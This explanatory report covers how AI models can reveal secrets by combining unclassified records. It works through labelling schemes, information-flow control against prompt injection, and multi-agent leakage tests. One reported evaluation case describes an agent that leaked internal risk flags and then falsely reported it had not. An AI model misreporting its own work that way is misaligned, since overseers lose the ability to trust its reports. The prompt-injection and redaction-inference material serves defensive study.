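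Under the memorandum, if the navy wanted to publish its fuel orders as a dataset, an official would have to consider what they revealed when combined with the port's schedule. No such check applies when an assistant combines the same information for a staff officer, because the memorandum covers only information that the government chooses to send outside government. It excludes sharing among federal employees and answers to Freedom of Information Act requests. Its rules on data assets also apply only to structured data, such as tables, so they would not cover a paragraph that interprets the table, although the paragraph might reveal more.

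It is unclear how well the check works. Data.gov, the government's public data catalogue, opened in May 2009, and about six months later security agencies raised concerns about the mosaic effect. They feared, for example, that someone could work out how often trucks moved between government sites. In Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014), the catalogue's director, Marion Royal, recalled only one time the team had asked an agency to review its data again. The catalogue then held more than 90,000 datasets.

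Royal concluded that the mosaic effect was probably not a huge threat at the time. But the record would look the same if reviewers were missing most of the dangerous combinations, since 90,000 datasets form about four billion pairs. David McClure, who had also worked on Data.gov, suspected that most agencies had only checked their own data for personal details.

### Old secrets and new models

AI has also changed the release of once-secret documents. In *AI and Declassification*, Adam Klein (2024) argued that it could speed up the work but also make the results more dangerous. Klein had chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which oversees American intelligence agencies, and has often argued for more openness.

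Agencies are supposed to review classified records for release after 25 years, but they have too few reviewers and the number of records is growing quickly. Bill Clinton's presidential library holds 4 terabytes of digital information, while Barack Obama's holds 250. The State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and by 2024 had used the models on more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. But if those reviewers judged one cable at a time, the models learned little about what several cables reveal together.

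Foreign governments can use models too. Reviewers usually cover secret words with black boxes, which leave the surrounding text visible and show how long the missing text is. Suppose the navy releases the summary with the day hidden, and the box before "March" is wide enough for two digits. That rules out the first nine days and leaves 22 possible dates, even without the details about the fuel and the tug. Klein worried more that a model could use stolen documents and earlier releases to learn how officials write about secret programmes. An adversary with both the original and redacted versions of a document could also check the model's guesses and improve it.

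Klein did not report a test of this, and he expected most of the guesses to be wrong. He thought a few good ones would justify the effort because human analysts could discard the rest. That assumes the analysts can recognise a good guess, which is difficult if the truth is still secret. The later experiments on anonymous accounts make his concern more plausible because models identified people from scattered details. However, none measured how well a model fills in redacted text.

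He recommended that agencies use models to try to break their own redactions before releasing a document. For new documents, he suggested replacing black boxes with short descriptions in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. A description such as "[A date in March]" doesn't reveal how many digits the date has. He also considered releasing less, or publishing summaries in place of redacted originals, but thought either would damage public trust too much.

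An agency cannot take back what it has released, so testing a document with today's models gives only limited assurance. A ship's sailing date would be useless to an adversary within weeks, but an informant's identity can stay dangerous for decades, during which much better models may be used to analyze the same page.

### Britain, Australia and joint guidance

Britain's general classification guidance addresses aggregation. The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* lists it among the matters for security advisers to consider. *Guidance 1.7*, a set of frequently asked questions, covers how to evaluate aggregated documents at OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification, and refers readers to the advisers' guidance. British officials can therefore find out where to take a concern about aggregation, but they must first notice that there may be a problem.

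Australia has dealt with aggregation and AI separately, both under its Protective Security Policy Framework. The framework's *Policy amendment* strengthened the guidance on classifying large collections of data, because storing data together compounds the risks. The framework's *Policy Advisory* on generative AI mainly covers which companies' products agencies may use with OFFICIAL information and how agencies should approve those products.

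The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* gives staff a useful test for inputs, which is to assume that anything they enter into a public AI tool could become public. Staff must also keep out anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher, and should check outputs for accuracy, fairness and bias. An officer could apply the input test separately to a fuel order, a leave notice with the names removed and a tug booking, and decide that publishing each one would do no harm, but the three together would give the tool everything it needed to work out the date. Applying the test to all three records together would probably prevent this.

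American security agencies and their foreign partners issued joint advice on AI data in May 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), presents data security as a way to keep AI results accurate and trustworthy. The advice recommends handling sensitive data in isolated areas of a processor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). That would make it harder for an intruder to reach the navy's records, but the staff officer would still get the sailing date in an unclassified summary.

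## How should a single AI output be labelled?

Under current rules, the staff officer has to notice when a summary has become sensitive. Software could do part of that job by attaching a sensitivity label, a machine-readable mark that controls who may see a file and what they may do with it. Most existing tools work out the label of an AI output from the labels of its inputs. They can catch a secret that a model copies, but they miss a conclusion that it derives, because no input carries a label for that conclusion. A second check on what the output reveals could catch some of these conclusions, but it would also raise many false alarms.

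### The lattice model

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the high-water mark a mathematical form. Denning wanted to stop programs from passing secrets to people who aren't allowed to read them. In the model, every file, variable and user belongs to a security class, and a set of rules defines which classes information may flow between, and in which direction. For example, information may flow from an unclassified file into a Secret one, but not the reverse.

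When a program computes something from inputs in classes A and B, the result belongs to class A ⊕ B, the least upper bound of the two. This is the lowest class that is at least as high as both. In a single ranking from Unclassified to Top Secret, it is the higher of the two. Denning's example of a system without a single ranking was a database of medical, financial and criminal records, where medical information ranks neither above nor below financial information. The least upper bound of those two is a class for files that may hold both. A lattice is an ordering in which every pair of classes has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

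For the naval summary, the calculation is:

Unclassified ⊕ Unclassified ⊕ Unclassified = Unclassified

The answer would be the same for 400 records, or for a model that could deduce the ship's whole route. Denning assumed that the class of a result does not depend on what the program does with its inputs, so a word count and a sailing date get the same label if they come from the same records. This assumption makes sense if the aim is to stop existing secrets from leaking, but it does not protect a secret that first appears in the result.

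A lattice can represent a sensitive combination if somebody has planned for it. Denning pointed out that a database owner can put names in one class and salaries in another, and control separately who sees them paired. The navy could likewise create categories for fuel, leave and harbour records and require a Secret clearance for anything that draws on all three. The summary would then be labelled Secret, but so would a note that only said the unit filed three fuel orders, 40 leave notices and one tug booking last month. And if the assistant worked out the date from food orders and a harbour pilot's roster, neither of which had been put in a category, the summary would be unclassified again.

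### Labels that creep upward

The high-water mark also produces labels that are too high. The sentence "the frigate is unavailable until May" inherited a Secret label from a report in which only the dockworker's role was secret, and any document that uses the sentence inherits the label too. Computer scientists call this label creep. It's worse for an agent that keeps a memory, because after opening one Secret report it may have to label even unrelated work Secret.

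*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread when several agents share a task. In the main experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, such as database searches, some of which introduced a high label. An agent that received information with a high label kept that label for the rest of the task. The team measured the share of calls that introduced a high label or ran under one. If four of the 20 calls introduce a high label, this share is at least 20%.

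When five agents passed messages through a central coordinator, the share was about 5 percentage points higher than when agents that needed to communicate did so directly, because the coordinator picked up labels from everyone. Adding agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also slowed the spread. But more direct links meant more connections for security staff to monitor. Gregory and colleagues concluded that good design isn't enough and that systems also need a way to lower labels. Their simulation had no such mechanism and used no language model. It therefore measures how far labels spread under a strict rule, but not how many were wrong.

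### How agents carry labels

Information-flow control software attaches labels to data and checks them as the data move. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version for AI agents built at Microsoft. It is mainly intended to defeat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. FIDES gives each message and search result one label for confidentiality and another for trustworthiness. It can't trace which parts of the input shaped a model's response, so it gives the response the combined label of everything the model received.

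A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text based on both. Before the agent sends an email, ordinary code checks that every recipient is on the list. The model takes no part in this check, so a message worded to manipulate the model can't create an exception.

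FIDES limits label creep by storing highly labelled results in variables. The model that plans the task receives only a variable's name and can pass it to another tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text, because the answer carries at most one bit of information. With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in a standard set of prompt-injection tests. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

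A single bit can still reveal the whole secret. In *Halkin v. Helms*, the government was protecting a yes or a no, and "does the unit sail on 12 March?" can also be answered with one word. An observer may also learn something from which tools an agent uses, which FIDES does not hide. *SPA* (2026) addresses part of this problem by also giving each step the label of whatever information caused it to run. If an agent checks tug bookings because a Secret message mentions a departure, the search itself becomes Secret.

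### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

An assistant often retrieves documents that it doesn't need, and their labels can raise the output's label for no good reason. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a way to remove them:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. Software removes the documents above a lower label and measures how much less likely the model is to give the same answer from the rest.
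3. If the likelihood barely changes, the model writes a new answer using only the remaining documents.
4. The user receives the new answer with the lower label.

The rewriting makes the method safe in the lattice sense, because the new answer can't contain anything from the removed documents, even if the software misjudges which documents mattered. In a test with 14 documents per question, each with its own label, the method found exactly the right set of labels 86% of the time. With news articles, which are harder, the smaller of two models lowered the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible.

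In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 12–14% of the inputs to language-model calls taken from open-source programs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool reads the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each word draws on earlier ones. Because a model can attend to an input without using it, the tool learns from labelled examples which inputs were used. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it correctly dropped 44–66% of those that did not.

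Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in methods, such as the one in *GIF* (2026), that measure how much an output changes when the input changes slightly. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to an input have almost no effect, even if that input decided the answer. Deleting one input at a time fails when inputs repeat the same information. If two leave notices mention the cancellation, removing either one changes nothing, so both can look irrelevant.

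None of these methods would help with the frigate, because the Secret report did influence the sentence about repairs, and a source can influence a sentence without making it sensitive. The methods could even make the naval problem worse. Suppose the assistant retrieves the unit's Secret deployment order along with the three unclassified records, and writes that the unit deploys on 12 March. Siddiqui and colleagues' method would try removing the order. A good model could still work out the date from the other records, so the new answer could contain the same date with an unclassified label. The method would have worked as designed, since it relies on the input labels being correct and sufficient for labelling the output.

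### Labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot already applies the high-water mark. According to Microsoft's documentation, it shows the highest-priority label among the items used in a response, and a new document based on labelled items inherits the highest one. The inherited label replaces a lower label set by hand but not a higher one, so an officer who recognises the sailing date can raise the label and expect it to stay. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for example because the destination file is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

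Some labels never reach the output. Microsoft warns that messages don't inherit the label of the Teams workspace that holds them, so a summary of messages in a Confidential team shows no such label. Copilot also doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats. In a calendar invitation, the label covers the body but not the date, time or recipients, so a user who asks only when a meeting takes place gets an unlabelled answer. When a ship is about to leave, the date and guest list of a meeting between its captain, the harbour office and the tug company might reveal more than the agenda.

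Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* asks organisations to decide whether label inheritance is enough or whether some agents need further rules. It mainly addresses the risk that an agent could turn labelled material into an unlabelled summary that passes through security filters. The naval unit needs a further rule for the opposite reason, since its records have no high label for a summary to inherit. The blog post *Copilot for Microsoft 365* also questions whether the highest source label is always right for a document that combines several files.

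### A two-part rule

The high-water mark is worth keeping for what it does well. An organisation can add a separate judgement of the finished text and use whichever label is higher:

Final label = the higher of (inherited label, judged label)

The judged label depends on what the output reveals to a reader who already knows what is public. The rule gives these results for the examples so far:

| Output | Inherited label | Judged label | Final label |
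|---|---|---|---|
| "The unit deploys on 12 March" | Unclassified | Secret | Secret |
| "Order no fresh food after 11 March" | Unclassified | Secret | Secret |
| "The unit filed 40 leave notices last month" | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| "The frigate is unavailable until May" | Secret | Unclassified | Secret |

Public knowledge can make an output need more protection or less. If the port has already announced the departure, the first sentence may need no protection, unless official confirmation would add something. The sentence about food looks harmless on its own, but a reader who knows that ships take on fresh food just before sailing could infer that the ship is about to leave. Ideally, the judgement would also cover what the same reader has learned from earlier answers, which is much harder to track.

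The frigate sentence keeps its Secret label because the second judgement can only raise a label. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly lets content classifiers block a release or pass it to someone else, but never approve one by themselves. If a reviewer misses something, the output is still at least as protected as it would have been under the high-water mark alone. But the rule doesn't reduce label creep, and an official still has to release the frigate sentence.

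A model has no legal authority to classify information, so a label higher than the sources' should be provisional, and the summary should be held back until an official with classification authority decides. If the official agrees with the higher label, the decision can go into the classification guide so that the next such summary doesn't need a new ruling.

The reviewer should read the whole output, since the sailing date doesn't depend on the last sentence alone. The reviewer should also have the source records. The content checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) receives all the records that may have contributed to a message, which helps it detect paraphrases and coded references. The checker answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could reveal the protected information.

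Even an unexplained refusal can reveal something. Denning noted that a program could leak information by changing a file's class, since a user who loses access learns that the class has changed. A colleague who can open the unit's paperwork summary every week except this one might guess that the ship is about to leave. Delaying all the summaries until the review is over would hide this, but it would slow down everyone who needs them.

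### Who should judge the content

Rules in a classification guide are the most predictable option. An official approves each rule in advance, and software can check whether a summary draws on fuel, leave and harbour records for the same unit. But rules about combinations of records have the same faults as the lattice categories for those records. A rule about content, such as "a sailing date is Secret until the ship leaves", is better because it applies whichever records reveal the date. However, a person or program then has to recognise a sailing date, including one hidden in a food order.

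A model could do that reading, but published tests of models as reviewers mostly cover an easier task. The U.S. Department of State's *State AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the cable-reviewing models mentioned earlier began with a three-month pilot on cables from 1995 to 1997. An official said in 2023 that the model was 97% as accurate as people, Federal News Network reported, and that people remained involved throughout the review. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cables human reviewers released. If they had released 97%, a program that released everything would have agreed with them just as often. The model also learned to repeat past decisions about existing documents, whereas a derived conclusion is new.

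A more recent test involved internal advice, which agencies can often withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. According to PulseAugur's *Local LLM classifies sensitive government documents, matching commercial models*, Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough for consumer hardware, identified such passages about as well as commercial models. With a local reviewer, the navy could check whether a possible sailing date was secret without sending it to an outside company.

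The model that writes the output shouldn't be the only one to check it. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published a joint test by Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing a public help page. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each agent, making 720 runs. A separate model checked each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safe handling of data.

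Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute. Agents usually met most of the individual criteria, but missing even one disqualified a run. Agents could do a task well and still reveal information they shouldn't have. In Singapore's runs of a task about a delayed delivery, two of the agents met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion each time. Agents writing public help pages sometimes included customers' details from internal support records.

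In one refund case, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. If the software had asked that agent whether the message was safe to send, the agent would probably have answered incorrectly.

The separate checking model did much better. People who reviewed a tenth of the runs agreed with it on 95.6% of the criteria in Korea's tests and 99.3% in Singapore's. The institutes had made the criteria as factual as possible, for example by asking whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than anything sensitive. An organisation could similarly turn each entry in its classification guide into a question, such as "does this text let a reader work out when a ship will sail?" Answering that takes more inference than looking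 for a password, so agreement would probably be lower. Most of the institutes' tasks tested whether agents passed on facts already in their sources, whereas TOP-Bench tested conclusions that agents had to put together.

Human reviewers know things that a guide doesn't contain, and some have the authority to decide. ARLIS (2024), a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, argued that declassification must remain "inherently human-centric", with software assisting the reviewer. But reviewing every AI output by hand would take far too long, so in practice a model would have to select which outputs people read.

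### Most alarms would be false

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 AI summaries a day, and 50 of them deserve a higher label than they inherited from their sources. A fairly good reviewing model might catch 90% of those 50 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve a higher label | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
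| All summaries | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the roughly 540 flags are right, or about one in 12. Harmless summaries outnumber the others by 199 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The same thing happens with anonymous accounts that rarely have a match.

The model is still useful. At five minutes each, checking the flagged summaries would take about 45 hours a day, or roughly six full-time staff, while checking all 10,000 would take more than 800 hours. But a person who has just cleared 11 harmless summaries may clear the twelfth too quickly. If the human reviewers also catch 90% of what reaches them, about 40 of the original 50 end up with the right label.

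Improving the catch rate to 99% would reduce the daily misses from five to fewer than one on average, but the number of flags would stay almost the same. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the flags to about 95, nearly half of them correct. An organisation should work on the catch rate if it mainly fears leaks, and on the rate of wrong flags if its reviewers are overwhelmed.

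Sending the reviewer fewer harmless summaries would also help. Many only repeat their sources, and the high-water mark already handles those reasonably well. Software could first look for statements that no single source supports. If 2,000 of the 10,000 summaries contained such a statement, and all 50 sensitive summaries were among them, the reviewer would raise about 98 false alarms instead of 498, and nearly a third of its flags would be correct. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the software would miss some derived conclusions and the remaining summaries would be harder to judge.

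False alarms also have to be cleared promptly. Under the two-part rule, each of the 498 harmless summaries carries a raised label until somebody removes it. If the assistant uses one as a source before then, the new summary inherits the label, and the reviewer's mistake causes label creep. The simplest protection is to keep provisionally labelled summaries out of the assistant's search results until a person has decided on their labels.

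## What if many harmless answers add up?

The two-part rule applies to one output at a time. Suppose a supply clerk asks the naval unit's assistant on Monday how much fuel the unit has ordered, on Wednesday who is on leave after the 10th, and on Friday which tugs the harbour has booked. Each answer repeats one unclassified record, and a reviewer would be right to pass all three. The clerk can now work out that the unit deploys on 12 March, but no output contains that date, so a reviewer has no sentence to label.

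Database researchers recognised this problem long before language models. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton warned that users might compromise a database by asking a series of questions and drawing inferences from the answers.

### The agency telephone directory

The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, which is classified as a whole even though each listing is unclassified. The computer scientist Sushil Jajodia called it the classic case in a 1991 workshop paper, collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, edited by Burns (1993).

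It is less clear what the agency is trying to hide. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues suggested several possibilities in *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey for the US government's National Computer Security Center. These included the total number of staff, the strength of each office and the identity of employees with special skills. Each would need a different limit, because half the directory might be enough to estimate the agency's size, while one listing could expose a specialist. They therefore recommended deciding what needs protection before writing any rule about quantity.

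*Aggregation and Inference* (Lunt, 1989) distinguishes the two problems in its title. As Ashby and colleagues report Teresa Lunt's definition, aggregation arises when somebody has explicitly declared a collection more sensitive than its items. Inference can arise without such a declaration. Software can enforce an aggregation rule by counting, once an official has chosen the limit. But a limit low enough to prevent the clerk's inference would stop almost everyone.

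Some real rules did rely on counting. Lunt's summary of the 1991 workshop describes a survey of classification guides by Vicky Ashby of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which found Army systems where five or fewer records were unclassified but more than five together were secret. A total or average over more than five records was also secret. One proposed fix was to limit each calculation to five records, but a user could ask for five and then for five more. Bill Maimone of Oracle suggested monitoring users and raising an alarm if anyone requested too many.

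Some participants thought the Army's rule protected the wrong thing, because the real secret was whatever a reader could infer from the records. In a clearer example from Ashby's survey, individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan behind them was classified.

### Counting what each person has seen

A database owner can avoid keeping histories by dividing the data in advance. Ashby and colleagues imagined 1,000 records in ten blocks of 100, where any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. Each user gets access to three blocks. No user can exceed the limit alone, but two users with no blocks in common can pool 600 records. Users will also sometimes need a record in a block they can't open.

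Another option is for the AI to give out one phone number at a time, as a switchboard operator does, and never the whole directory. It can check that the user at least knows the employee's name. This becomes impractical when there are many requests. Reviewing logs afterwards is easier, but reviewers can find a collection only after someone has assembled it, and a patient user can gather records slowly enough to look normal.

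Full protection would require the system to remember everything each user has seen, a task that Ashby and colleagues said had "seemed insurmountable". Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, offered a method for simple cases. An administrator defines a secret, such as the staff list of one building, and sets a threshold *t*. If *D* is the set of protected records the user has already seen, and *R* is the set that a new answer would reveal, the system answers only if:

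|*D* ∪ *R*| ≤ *t*

The vertical bars mean the number of different records, so seeing the same record again doesn't increase the total. With a threshold of 300, a user who has seen 290 listings can request 20 more if 12 of them are repeats, because the total is then 298. A request for five new listings after that would fail.

The method also counts requests that describe the same records in a different way. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a request for the division's staff counts towards the building's limit. But the method handles only simple queries on a single table. An AI assistant could answer "most people in Building 1 speak Farsi" without displaying any listings, and the formula can't determine how many records that answer reveals. Choosing *t* also raises the missile silo puzzle again.

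### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms had a rule that restricted people based on what they had seen rather than how much. An analyst with inside information about one oil company was not allowed to advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash turned this rule into an algorithm in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

The system groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. It also keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, recording who has opened what. When a user requests a file, the system does the following:

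1. It finds every file the user has already opened.
2. It checks that each of them either belongs to the same company as the requested file or belongs to a different conflict class.
3. If all of them pass, it opens the file and updates the table. If any fails, it refuses.

New users have empty rows, so they can open any file first. An analyst who opens a file on Oil Company A can still open one on Bank A, but can no longer open anything on Oil Company B. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would have blocked Oil Company A instead.

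Two analysts with the same job and clearance can therefore have different permissions, depending on what each has read, which ordinary security labels don't record. In Brewer and Nash's example, a manager wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's work on a company. To decide whether this is safe, the manager needs to know which files the analyst has opened, and the analyst's clearance doesn't show that. Brewer and Nash concluded that the standard military model of labels and clearances could not represent the policy. Sandhu (1992) disagreed in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* and proposed enforcing it with a lattice of labels.

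Information can also get around the wall through a shared file. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies notes about Oil Company A into Bank A's file, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's file only if they can't read unsanitised information about any other company. A shared memory in an AI assistant creates the same problem. If the assistant saves the tug booking from one person's conversation and uses it to answer someone else, the second person's history won't show that they opened a harbour record.

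The wall has to apply to a person across every program they use. Brewer and Nash warned that if the system kept a separate history for each combination of user and program, an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. An assistant that loses its record of Monday's question when the clerk opens a new chat on Wednesday has the same weakness.

The navy could adapt the rule by letting each person see any two of the three kinds of record. The clerk would get answers about fuel and leave but be refused on Friday. But the staff officer who writes the weekly summary needs all three. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm covering five competing companies needs at least five analysts, and more if several analysts choose the same company. Such a firm can hire another analyst, but splitting the staff officer's job between two people would leave nobody able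 to write the summary.

### When the losses can be calculated

Thresholds and walls depend on judgement about how much is too much. Differential privacy replaces part of that judgement with a calculation. It applies to programs that add random noise when answering questions about a dataset, so that each answer would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different.

Let *M* be such a program, let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ in one person's data, and let *y* be any answer. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every choice of *x*, *x′* and *y*:

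e^(−ε) ≤ P[*M*(*x*) = *y*] / P[*M*(*x′*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε

The number ε is the privacy-loss parameter. Suppose somebody who knows everyone else's data wants to know whether Ana has a certain illness. One answer can multiply or divide the odds they give to her having it by at most e^ε, whatever they knew beforehand.

Steinke (2022), in *Composition Basics*, explains what happens after several answers. If the program adds fresh, independent noise each time, the probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratios therefore multiply, and the exponents add:

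ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

This result is called basic composition. At ε = 0.1, one answer can change the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Fifty such answers would each pass a review that allowed 0.1 at a time, but their total ε is 5, so the bound is e^5, or about 148. Someone with a 1% suspicion about Ana could reach at most 1.1% after one answer, and at most about 60% after fifty.

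The factor of 148 is a worst case. Steinke shows that nobody can improve on basic composition if the guarantee must hold for every possible series of answers, but that a tighter bound exists if we accept a small chance of exceeding it. If that chance is one in a million, the total for the fifty answers falls from 5 to about 4.0, and the factor falls to about 53.

An organisation can also fix the total ε first and add more noise to each answer. For one count of people at ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. Under basic composition, keeping fifty counts within the same total requires noise with a standard deviation of about 707 on each count. That much noise hardly matters for a count of 100,000 people in a city, but it would make a count of a ship's crew useless.

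Teaching slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, show how software can enforce the limit. The dataset starts with a privacy budget. If enough of the budget is left for a new question, the software answers and subtracts the amount used. Otherwise it refuses. The guarantee holds even if analysts choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Differential privacy protects individuals, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to the sailing date. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information is in a dataset. Near, Darais and colleagues' slides on that guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, include among the conditions for a private analysis that it reveals something useful about the population. But for the navy, the secret may be a fact about the whole population. Suppose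 the assistant reports, with noise, that about 190 sailors have had their leave cancelled. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular sailor is among them, but the total still reveals that the ship is about to leave.

Noise is also harder to add to free text than to counts. A count changes by at most one when one person's data change, so engineers can calculate how much noise to add. A sentence such as "the harbour has booked a tug for 12 March" has no comparable limit. Moving the date by a random number of days would hide it, but the harbour office would send the tug on the wrong day. If the assistant gives the true date every time, no finite ε bounds the privacy loss. Some methods randomise the words of a text within a privacy budget, but a guarantee about individual words doesn't cover what several true sentences imply together.

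### Agents that each hold one part

In many organisations, several AI agents would each hold some of the pieces, such as one for personnel, one for purchases and one for the harbour. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether such agents could stop somebody who questions them in turn from piecing together sensitive information. In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

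The team built 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions to piece together. No agent could reach either conclusion from its own table. The questioner, always the model Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask. It didn't have to work out where the pieces were, so the test shows roughly how much a well-informed attacker could learn.

The researchers compared six ways for the defending agents to decide whether to answer. In the simplest, an agent reasons step by step using only its own table. In the other five, agents also know which combinations are sensitive, much as they would from a classification guide, and some can see past questions. In the "theory of mind" defence, an agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and might do with the answer. Two defences use votes, and a single vote to block is enough. In one, the same agent votes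 several times, and in the other, all the agents pool their histories and vote together.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach, and the second is the percentage of harmless conclusions the questioner reached.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
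| With sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| With combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Joint vote with pooled histories | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With Qwen3-32B and the simplest defence, the questioner reached sensitive and harmless conclusions equally often, 68.9% of the time. Nearly a third of the harmless attempts failed although there was no reason to refuse them, so some of the sensitive conclusions counted as blocked were probably missed because the questioner or the agents made ordinary mistakes.

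Access to past questions raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1%. It helped Gemini only a little, and Qwen3-32B blocked less with the history than without it. A stored history is useful only if the model can work out what it reveals as a whole. Newer models may be better at this, since GPT-5, the strongest of the three, gained the most.

Compared with simple reasoning, theory of mind blocked far more in the two weaker models but lowered their success on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points. The joint vote blocked slightly less and left harmless tasks about as successful as before. Patil and colleagues concluded that the joint vote gives the best balance, but in their results this is true only for Gemini. Averaging the blocking rate and the success rate on harmless tasks puts repeated voting slightly ahead for Qwen3-32B and a history of past questions slightly ahead for GPT-5.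 With 119 scenarios, differences of about a point are too small to rank the methods.

They also counted how often a defence got both halves of a matched pair right, by blocking the sensitive conclusion and allowing the harmless one. The best defence did this for 61.8% of pairs. An office assistant would see a larger share of harmless requests, because most people who ask several related questions are just doing their jobs. A defence that stops many harmless tasks would quickly annoy them.

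### What a limit on accumulation needs

To stop the clerk on Friday, the navy's assistant would have to link that day's question to the ones the same person asked on Monday and Wednesday. It would need a user identity that stays the same across chats, devices and agents, and a record of past answers, which is itself a sensitive collection. The record should include answers as well as questions, since the answer to "anything unusual this week?" could reveal a great deal or nothing.

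The assistant would also need some idea of what the clerk already knows. Jajodia thought this was impossible to determine precisely. Researchers often simplified the problem by assuming that users know only what is in the database, and Brewer and Nash's wall likewise counts only what a person has read on the system. If the port publishes its tug schedule, the clerk can read it instead of asking the third question, and the assistant will have no reason to react to the first two.

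Thomas Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel proposed a less strict assumption in another paper in Burns's collection. Their software looks for a chain of reasoning from the visible data to the secret and lists the outside facts a user would need to complete it. Each fact has a score, which can depend on how likely the user is to know it. The fact that ships take on extra fuel before a voyage would score close to zero, while a private arrangement between the harbour and the tug company would score high. If even the lowest-scoring chain has a high enough score, the data can stay available. The navy could make a similar estimate with the uplift test proposed for court cases, giving the model the clerk's past answers to start from.

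Some inferences are weak enough to allow. Jajodia gave the example of an aircraft whose destination is secret but whose fuel requirement is not. The amount of fuel narrows down the destination, but if many airports require the same amount, the clue may be too weak to justify giving the whole refuelling crew security clearance.

Keeping a record of each person's questions does not stop people who cooperate. One clerk can ask about leave and fuel while another asks about the tug, just as 168 people could each have requested one Army unit's ratings in *Taylor*. A privacy budget avoids this because everyone draws on the same total. The navy could likewise treat all its staff as one person, but then the first two people to ask about leave and fuel would use up the allowance, and the harbour office could not look up its own tug.

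Refusals can also reveal information, as when a colleague suddenly can't open the weekly summary. Lunt's workshop summary describes the same problem in software that rejects or reclassifies what users enter. Users could work out the software's rule by watching which entries it accepts, and the rule itself might be sensitive, such as one that makes all flights to Baghdad top secret.

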